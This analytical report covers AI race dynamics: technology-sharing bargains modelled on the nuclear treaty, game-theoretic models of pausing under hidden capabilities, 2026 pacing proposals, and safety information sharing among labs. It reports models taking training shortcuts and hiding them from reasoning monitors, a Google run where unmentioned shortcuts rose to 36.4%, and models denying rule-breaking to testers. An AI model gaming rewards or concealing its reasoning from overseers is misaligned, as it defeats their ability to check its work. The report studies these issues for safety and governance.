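In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states. There are nine today, although about 40 countries have the ability to build a bomb. The treaty is not the only reason the number is so low, because many countries without nuclear weapons have an ally that would use its own to defend them. Historians also disagree about whether the United States saw help with civilian nuclear technology as part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite a opposing view from Dane Swango, who argues that the United States made no such commitment when it ratified the treaty. It also helped some countries that had not joined. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was necessary to get other countries to sign, whatever the Americans intended.

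A more serious objection is that the help itself helped spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced threats to their security. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Iran, for example, ran secret experiments from 1988 to 1992 in which it extracted plutonium from material it had irradiated in the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied (Fuhrmann, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations).

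Some of this evidence concerns help given without a promise in return. Fuhrmann's period begins 20 years before the treaty came into force, and India and Pakistan, his two case studies, never signed it. Stafford and Trager note that he also found treaty members less likely to start a weapons program. But the objection remains, because in their model the follower's ability to race makes the leader keep its word. A leader that shares technology in this way deliberately keeps its rival within reach of the dangerous technology. If the bargain breaks down, the follower is much stronger than it would have been without help.

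The treaty now faces that test. North Korea left in 2003 and has built nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in March 2026 Reuters' *Iranian Lawmakers Review Possibility of Leaving NPT* (2026) reported that Iran's parliament was considering an exit. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman asked what benefit there was in a treaty whose powerful members denied Iran its rights and bombed its facilities. John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) reported that in September some lawmakers were trying to hurry the exit bill through. An exit was still under debate in November, according to *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

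Iran argues that the other side broke the deal, so it may resume. The follower in the model makes the same kind of threat. But Stafford and Trager let their players punish each other only by racing, and leave conflict and sabotage to future work. A leader that can bomb the follower's laboratories has less reason to share technology in exchange for restraint. The follower also risks being attacked if it proves that its threat is real. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, criticizes Iran for bluffing. Iran boasted that it had everything it needed for a bomb, then asked the world to believe that it would never build one.

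The comparison with AI has another weakness. Nuclear weapons already existed in 1968, and the states that had them could share reactors while keeping bomb designs secret. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares older knowledge of the same kind that leads to the breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology to govern in the same way. If so, there may be no separate peaceful form of AI that a leader could safely share, and the leader would have to share only outdated knowledge.

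### What is a unit of knowledge?

Stafford and Trager acknowledge that they do not say how to measure knowledge in the real world. They suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Rosenstock criticized their model for treating knowledge as a single amount.

The criticism matters because a unit in the model gives the follower an income, keeps the follower able to race, and spares both players an accident. The follower can also see at once that it has received the unit. A real disclosure may do only some of these things.

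Neither paper adapts the bargain to different kinds of disclosure, so the rest of this section is this report's own extension. It keeps the worked example's numbers and a starting gap of 2, at which the original bargain holds by a small margin.

| What the leader gives | Does the follower's threat survive? | Does it avoid accidents? | Can the follower check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the leader's computers | No, it weakens with each discovery | Mostly | Yes, but the leader can change the model later |
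| A copy of the model's weights | Partly | Mostly, unless the follower alters the model | Yes, by running it |
| A recipe | Yes | Only some of them | Yes, at the cost of following it |
| An existence fact | Yes, and it grows | No | Only if the leader gives a demonstration |

Suppose Alder lets Birch use its older models over the internet. Birch can earn money with them, but its engineers learn little about how to build one. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote and rightly class it with payments. After Alder's first discovery, Birch is 3 steps behind in what it can build for itself. The table of values shows that a leader with a gap of 3 gains by ending the bargain, and Alder would also regain sole use of everything it had lent. Birch can foresee this, so it races from the start. The nuclear equivalent is to sell reactor fuel without enrichment technology. *Balancing global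 uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) looks for ways to meet the world's demand for nuclear energy without spreading that technology. This is safer for the supplier, but a customer that can't make its own fuel has little leverage if the supplier stops delivering.

If Alder hands over the weights, it can't take them back. Birch can train the model further, distill it into others, or use it to write research code, so it keeps more of its threat to race. Birch still doesn't know how Alder made the model, and may be unable to make the next one. It avoids the accidents Alder had during training and testing, but it can cause new ones by removing safeguards.

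**Sharing a recipe** is closest to what Stafford and Trager have in mind, because Birch learns to do what Alder did and the gap stays at 2. But Birch has to train its own model, which could cause an accident. Suppose each recipe requires one attempt, and the attempt is as likely to cause an accident as original research. Alder then gains 25.6 by sharing and 26.0 by keeping its knowledge, so the bargain fails. The bargain works only if the recipe removes nearly a third of the risk or more, so Alder has a selfish reason to include a record of what went wrong in its own research.

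When Alder shares a recipe, it is also hard for either company to check that the other is keeping its promise. If Birch's attempt fails, it may not know whether Alder left something out or its own engineers made a mistake. The British laser builders often had the same problem. The AI agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested usually failed when they had a paper without its code, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. Alder has to work out whether Birch is using its chips to follow an old recipe or to do the research it promised not to do.

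If Alder tells Birch only that something is possible, Birch gains nothing unless it breaks the bargain and looks for the method. Such an **existence fact** therefore can't reward Birch for keeping the bargain, and it tempts Birch to break it. In the original model, a follower can see how far the leader has got, but its chance of a discovery is 40% whether it is exploring new ground or retracing the leader's steps. Stafford and Trager suggest "proof of the possible" as a subject for later work.

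Suppose that knowing a step is possible raises a follower's chance of taking it to 50%. Birch then expects to gain 4.2 by racing from a gap of 2, compared with −2.4 under the original bargain, so it refuses even if Alder offers full units of knowledge. It would accept only if it were about nine steps behind. Any impressive result Alder announces could have this effect, so a leader that hopes to trade older technology for its rival's agreement to stop racing has a reason to keep quiet about its newest work.

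A package of the recipe for an older model, its weights, and the record of its failures might come closer to a unit than any of these alone. The weights would give Birch an income immediately, without a training run of its own. Birch could also test the recipe on a small part of the model and compare the result with the weights, which would make it harder for Alder to leave out a step. The recipe would let Birch resume the race if Alder stopped sharing, which gives Alder a reason to keep sharing.

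## Models of pausing when rivals can see, or cannot see, each other's work

In the bargain Stafford and Trager studied, the leader keeps the follower out of the race by giving away technology. If both developers would rather stop than race, neither has to give anything away, but each needs to know whether the other has stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favor a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said a deal to pause would be very hard to enforce.

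In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask what two firms would do without an enforceable agreement. Both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from their technology. The firms can respond to each other as they go, unlike in the static race models, where they choose only once.

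### When to stop

A firm that keeps advancing for another moment raises all its future profits by a small percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. It should therefore stop when:

proportional gain in profit from advancing ≤ hazard

Fudenberg and Koh calculate the gain for a firm whose rival is level with it and has just stopped. The stopping threshold is the first moment when this gain no longer exceeds the hazard.

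In one of their examples, if a unit of time is a year, this gain is always 80% a year. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows continuously at 40% a year. It equals the gain after about 3.5 years, so that is the threshold.

Suppose Alder and Birch both reach the threshold and Alder stops. Birch sees this at once and stops too, because it would gain too little from continuing alone to justify the hazard. Alder can therefore end the race by stopping. It has good reason to do so, because continuing would not be worth the hazard even if Birch stopped, and would be worth even less if Birch continued. Each firm can work this out about the other, so neither goes past the threshold in any equilibrium.

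This limits the race but doesn't make it safe. With the numbers above, firms that reach the threshold have run a 78% risk of disaster by then. A firm whose rival made no progress would stop after about 1.9 years, after running a 44% risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm always stops between these two points. The gap between them depends on how much being ahead increases a firm's market share.

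### Seeing a stop too late

The argument fails if Birch does not notice that Alder has stopped. Until Birch notices, its technology keeps improving while Alder's does not, so Alder's profits fall. Alder also remains in danger because Birch is still advancing.

Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In their simplest version, the hazard is constant and already high enough that each firm would stop at once if the other did. The critical average delay is then:

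(hazard − own gain + rival's loss) ÷ (discount rate × own gain)

"Own gain" is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, and "rival's loss" is the rate at which it lowers the rival's. Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard of 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in a year of racing. They set the own gain at 50%, the rival's loss at 25% and the discount rate at 10%. With these values, the critical delay is 15 years, and it is hard to imagine an AI developer hiding a halt from its rivals for that long.

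The problem is smaller when firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped. Each firm would like to stop second, because it earns more if it keeps advancing until it learns that its rival has stopped, so both may wait for the other to stop first. But the firm that stops second gains only the extra profit it earns during the detection delay, while every month of waiting puts everything at risk. When detection is fast, the firms overshoot the threshold on average by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay.

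### Doubting the rival

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. Both firms in the model know the true hazard, but this type could stand for a real developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, or a government that wants to win at any cost.

With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones of trust:

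| Each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Never stop, in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Stop at once in one equilibrium, and never stop in another |
| Above 17% | Can still stop at once, and become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

At a trust level of 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%. In the middle zone, a firm will stop on a date when it expects a rational rival to stop too, but it will not stop first. Two firms that both prefer to stop may race to disaster because each expects the other to continue.

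The required trust is this low only because racing is so dangerous in this example. If the hazard is 60% a year instead of 100%, the formulas show that firms stop only if each thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to be rational.

### Why faster detection can do harm

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms do not always find it easier to stop when they can detect each other's stops sooner. Suppose Alder thinks there is an 8% chance that Birch is rational, and the hazard is again 100% a year. The table shows what Alder can expect from four plans, in multiples of its current yearly profit. The first two plans assume that a rational Birch will stop on an agreed date.

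| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Continue until Birch has visibly stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, Alder does best to stop on the agreed date, because waiting for proof would keep it in danger too long to justify the extra information. With a delay of one year, proof comes soon enough that Alder does better to wait. Birch reasons the same way, so neither stops on the date. Neither wants to stop first either, because a rational rival would still take too long to follow, so they race forever.

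When the average delay is three months, going first becomes better than racing forever, because a rational Birch would follow quickly. The agreed date still doesn't work, but one of the firms may now be willing to go first. With these numbers, early stopping disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.5 years, and firms become willing to go first when it falls below about six months.

Even then, the recovery is incomplete. If detection takes three months, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that two rational firms have at most a 60% chance of racing forever. Instant detection would lower this limit to 32%, and lowering it further would require more trust between the firms.

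These results also depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the threat of renewed racing might support an earlier stop, but it might also sustain a race beyond the threshold. If the danger continues after everyone stops, firms should compare the gain from advancing with:

yearly rise in the hazard ÷ (discount rate + hazard)

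Suppose the discount rate is 10%, and the hazard is 10% and rising by 4 percentage points a year. The result is 20%, so a firm that would gain 15% by advancing should stop. If the hazard is already 30% and rising equally fast, the result is only 10%, and the same firm should continue because it has less of a future left to protect.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

The two economists' second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows firms to restart and lets danger continue during a pause. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Once it is above, the hazard rises or stays the same as the leader's capability moves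 further above the threshold.

*Racing* means going at full speed, and *pacing* means keeping the most advanced capability at the safety threshold. Because the hazard can grow during a race, the paper summarizes it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard.

Suppose that *g* is 0.5. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α of 60% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate β of 30%. If both race, each one's profits grow at α − β, or 30% a year. If both pace, they grow half as fast, at 15%, but without danger. Racing therefore adds 15 percentage points of growth, and pacing is at least as good if:

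effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% a year

The model also has a higher cutoff, above which racing is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose Alder is slightly ahead of Birch, and Birch will race whatever happens. If Alder slows to the pace of safety for a while, it gives up half of its 60% growth but avoids the hazard until Birch catches up. Slowing is worthwhile if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 30%.

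The table gives the value of each course, in multiples of current yearly profit, for two firms that both start at the threshold. It assumes a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 40%. The discount rate must exceed α − β for the value of a safe race to be finite.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| 20% | 3.3 | 4.0 | Either |
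| 40% | 2.0 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

Greater danger makes cooperation easier here because firms have more to lose. At 20%, both would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone if its rival intends to race regardless.

Faster progress on safety also favors pacing, because firms give up less by waiting for it. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 6% and 12%, so at a hazard of 10%, firms that could previously only race can now pace. The model includes only firms' lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to society.

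In the pacing equilibrium, the leader makes the larger sacrifice because it waits while the firm that is behind goes at full speed to catch up. Both firms then pace. The leader accepts this only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise, the wait would be so long and dangerous that the leader would rather race and keep its lead.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

In this basic version, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. The paper then adds a deployment lag, which hides each new capability for a fixed period. Both firms promise to pace, and each threatens to race forever if it discovers the other has cheated.

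A firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival finds out. The rival's threat still costs it something, but less as the hidden period grows, because it keeps its lead in the race that follows. With the numbers above, the paper's formulas give these limits:

| Effective hazard | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | None, because racing pays better anyway |
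| 16% | About 3 months |
| 20% | About 18 months |
| 25% | Almost 4 years |
| 30% or more | Any length |

Hidden capabilities matter most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the hidden period by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. A shorter hidden period makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing by both firms is also an equilibrium if capabilities stay hidden for any time, whatever the hazard.

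*Racing to Ruin* is less optimistic about faster detection because its firms doubt each other's rationality. In the second paper, each firm knows that the other wants to maximize profit and will respond to evidence. Unlike real developers, both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is.

Delaying a model's release out of caution can lengthen the time it stays hidden from rivals. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A rival that knew nothing about Mythos during that time would have had information four months out of date. In the example, a four-month delay would be too long to sustain pacing at a hazard of 16%.

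### The calls to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, AI developers began to discuss pacing in public. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

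In September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto summarizes its three stages in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. AI companies would first admit independent evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and finally there would be some international coordination that included China. Anthropic committed to the first stage.

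Rivals could see the essay and the promise, but couldn't tell from either how fast Anthropic was moving. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis all expressed support, which was easy to do. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. This was more useful, because an evaluator could later report that a company was not slowing down.

Governments responded differently. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reported that President Trump dismissed the risks, saying they "won't happen", and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, the chief executives' support gave each company some reason to think its rivals were rational, while the governments' responses made each country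 look more like a player that never stops.

### What evaluators can pass on

An evaluator inside a company can tell rivals how capable the company's models are without telling them how to build one. METR has done something similar at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that much of this speedup came from the help of AI itself.

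Rivals therefore learned how Anthropic's pace had changed, but not the methods behind the change. If the companies had agreed to limit their pace, rivals would have known from this that Anthropic was not doing so. They had no such agreement, so rivals could equally take the estimate as a reason to hurry. A single review also covers only one period. To shorten the hidden period in the model, evaluators would have to report regularly, and rivals would have to believe them.

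Amodei's essays call for evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, but this promise has proved hard to keep. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving evaluators only some of that access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies could ease this problem by letting evaluators see enough to judge capability and speed while withholding the details of the training method. But evaluators who cannot see everything might miss a hidden project, which is the form of cheating that matters most in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

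### Anthropic delays a training run

In a second essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. WPXI reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

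Competitors could see the announcement but not the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule.

Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already stated in its October 26 filing to go public that it was delaying a training run for more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something. Rivals that read the filing could have known about the delay a month before it made headlines.

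It is harder to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which gives no sign that investors expected the delay to do much harm. The rise does not show that they welcomed it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. If the delay did Anthropic little harm, it would be weak evidence of the company's intentions.

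WPXI's report from the day of the announcement mentions no rival that slowed down in return, but a few days is too short to judge. Even if rivals keep going at full speed for months, this will not show that they reject pacing, because in the pacing equilibrium a follower also goes at full speed until it has caught up. Observers can distinguish pacing from plain racing only after that, by whether the follower slows down or overtakes.

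Anthropic did at least act without waiting for others. Tech Trenches cites an earlier pledge by the company to slow down only if every rival did the same. If all developers make that kind of promise, each will wait for the others to slow down first.

### How much time it bought

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that the delay gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results of the group's model of AI progress. The figures are medians, and those for the waiting periods assume that developers observe these periods the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

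| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

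Lifland thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low. It is so much shorter than six weeks partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The same action can therefore noticeably shrink a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model as Lifland in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These waits achieve little because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add that much time. Their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation, since both estimates come from the same model.

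Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how fast safety can catch up, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes as given. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress. Amodei says American companies usually lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. If Lifland is right, American developers could not pace for long enough on their own, even if they could see everything inside one another's laboratories. They would also need China to slow down and to let outsiders confirm that it had.

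## Sharing safety findings between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange some safety information, and in 2026 they have been trying to exchange more, but they have no agreement to slow down together.

| Channel | What rivals receive | What each company keeps | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports of threats, vulnerabilities and attempts at copying | Apparently, its methods for making models safer | In use, but limited |
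| Tests of each other's models | A record of how a model behaves | Weights, training methods and unreleased models | Done in 2025; a formal agreement was under negotiation in September |
| Standards body | Common rules, perhaps including rules for reporting accidents | Not yet decided | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Publication | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Everything else | Continuing |

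### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Amazon and Meta as members too. In March 2025 the four founders signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances unique to frontier AI". Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works.

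The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the agreement doesn't seem to cover techniques for making a dangerous model safer. If so, a member might learn that a rival's model had become worryingly autonomous without learning how the rival brought it under control. The other members would still learn from the report that a model can now do something new.

In 2026 the companies began using the Forum against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that they share information to detect distillation campaigns, identify who is behind them and stop them. A copier that spreads its questions across accounts at all three companies may look like an ordinary customer to each, so the companies can catch more copiers by sharing information.

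OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can cooperate unusually easily against the copying of their models, because all three lose from it and none gains an advantage over the other two by reporting it. Sharing this information protects their profits as well as the public. The companies argue that copied models often lack safeguards, and US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The three companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

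Hindustan Times also reports that the exchange remains limited because the companies are unsure what antitrust law lets them share. Just Security states that US companies are not working together against such copying at all, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's confirmation that it takes part in the exchange. Both accounts say antitrust law is holding back cooperation.

### Testing each other's models

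In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

A tester from a rival company typically works through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send questions to another's model. The tester learns how the model behaves but not why. Suppose the tester finds that the model often denies breaking rules. The model may have picked up the habit from examples in its training data, or its developer may have accidentally rewarded it for hiding mistakes. The tester would need the developer's training records to tell which.

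Birch has those records, so it probably learns more from the test than Alder does. It receives a list of failures its own staff missed and can trace each one to a cause. Felstead gives this as a main reason for cross-testing, since every company has its own blind spots.

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to continue such tests. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would keep the data. A company that kept the test transcripts could use them to train its own model. But deleting them may make the tests less useful, because the tester can't then compare a model's answers with the next version's or prove what it saw if the other company disputes the result.

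The restriction to commercial models matters more, because customers are already using those models by the time a rival finds a fault. Elon Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI canceled the release of a model over safety concerns, and an agreement limited to commercial models would not have let Anthropic examine it. Such an agreement would also not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

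The companies also have to trust each other enough to take the results seriously. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote to his old colleagues that it is hard to lead rivals by example after alienating them. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) adds that Anthropic restricts the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development because it fears helping developers with weaker safeguards.

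### A standards body without the government

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI, backed by the US government. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Li's article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) relays a report that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, then stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

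OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

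SAFA's planned tasks are to support outside testing before a model's release, define how companies must carry out their voluntary safety promises, accredit auditors and write rules for reporting accidents. The reporting rules could do the most to help companies learn from each other. A company that chooses which accidents to disclose will be tempted to pick the least embarrassing ones, and a common rule would limit that choice. But rivals would learn little if the reports went only to SAFA's staff, or if each company could remove the technical details.

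The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some. They also had not settled on a definition of a frontier model. They did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve much, since companies sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

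### A mistake in Google's training

A company can also publish a safety finding, which shares it with every rival at once. On October 13, 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a mistake in one of its training runs. Models in reinforcement learning often find shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job properly. Google penalized shortcuts, and in this run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

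Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% without the mistake to 36.4% with it. A developer that looked only at the first figure would have thought the penalty was working, and one that relied on the written reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts. Even if the total number of shortcuts had halved, the number the model didn't mention would have risen by more than 60%.

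The likely explanation is that a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up a shortcut or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Birch can use this finding without Google's code or weights. It can check whether any of its own penalties depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, and remove those that do. It also learns to look for shortcuts a model doesn't mention, instead of counting the ones it does. OpenAI had already warned publicly that models can learn to obscure their reasoning. Google added an example from its own training and a measure of how large the effect can be, which should help a safety team persuade busy engineers to check their penalties.

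The account also tells Birch several things about Google:

- Google penalizes shortcuts in training, so its models presumably take enough of them to be worth the trouble.
- It can detect shortcuts that a model doesn't admit to, or it could not have counted them.
- Its training system is complicated enough for a penalty to reach the wrong text by accident.
- Its model concealed some shortcuts even without the mistake, so reading the reasoning was never a complete check.

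None of this would help Birch build a copy of Gemini. A competitor would gain most from the method of detecting hidden shortcuts, which the percentages alone do not reveal. With a good detector, Birch could train a model that finishes its work properly, and customers would pay more for that.

### Separating safety knowledge from capability knowledge

Google's warning and a shortcut detector would both count as safety research, but only the warning could be shared with a rival at almost no commercial cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer, is a larger example of safety research with commercial value. Researchers intended it to align models with human wishes, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more capability research.

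In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined the problem for rival states such as the United States and China. They considered whether cooperation in each area of research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They concluded that two areas may be suitable for cooperation, shared protocols and ways to verify what another party is doing with AI.

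Companies face different stakes, because they worry about lost sales more than national security. But similar questions separate the kinds of safety knowledge they might exchange:

| What a company shares | Does it improve a rival's model? | What does it reveal about the sender? |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that penalizing reasoning hides shortcuts | Hardly | A past mistake |
| A method for detecting hidden shortcuts | Yes, by improving training | How it grades its models |
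| A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon | Not directly, but it shows which skills matter | Its standing, if it includes its own scores |
| A report of an agent escaping a test environment | Rarely | What the agent can do, and how weak the controls were |
| A way to verify a pause | No | Little, until the sender lets others use it on its own computers |

Companies can therefore separate the two kinds of knowledge fairly well for warnings, accident reports and verification methods, but not for techniques that make a model more reliable, because reliability is also part of what they sell. An exchange limited to harmless findings would leave out these techniques, which may do the most for safety.

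A company might still hesitate to share a finding that contains no capability knowledge, because of what it reveals about the company. Companies could reduce this problem by sending the details to a trusted third party, which would pass on the lesson without naming the company or the model. But rivals would then find it harder to judge whether the lesson applied to their own systems.

### Why safety research stays inside

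*On closed-door AI safety research* collects testimony that the leading developers keep some of their safety work private. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company did publish most of its research on existential risk, but that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said their company favors publishing safety research but does not publish all of it.

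The essay suggests several commercial reasons for withholding such work. A company may want business customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It may expect stricter laws and want to be the first to comply. If it has found a safety technique that costs too much to use, publishing it would invite criticism for not using it. It may also be reluctant to publish a problem it cannot solve. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that publishing a problem was much harder without a solution.

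Google's account of its training mistake passes that test, because the remedy was to stop penalizing the reasoning. Rivals may hear about many accidents with known fixes but few unsolved ones, which they most need to know about.

There are also innocent explanations, which the author thinks probably account for most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and many improvements are small pieces of engineering. Some findings, such as a working method for getting around a released model's safeguards, would help attackers. The essay's evidence is mainly public comments and a few private conversations. It makes a good case that companies withhold some safety research, but it can't show how much of the withheld research matters or how often the motive is commercial. The author calls parts of the argument speculative.

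The self-driving car industry provides better evidence of the commercial motive. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry in 2025 and found that companies kept crash data private partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Some also feared that the way they collected and labeled the data would reveal how their systems worked.

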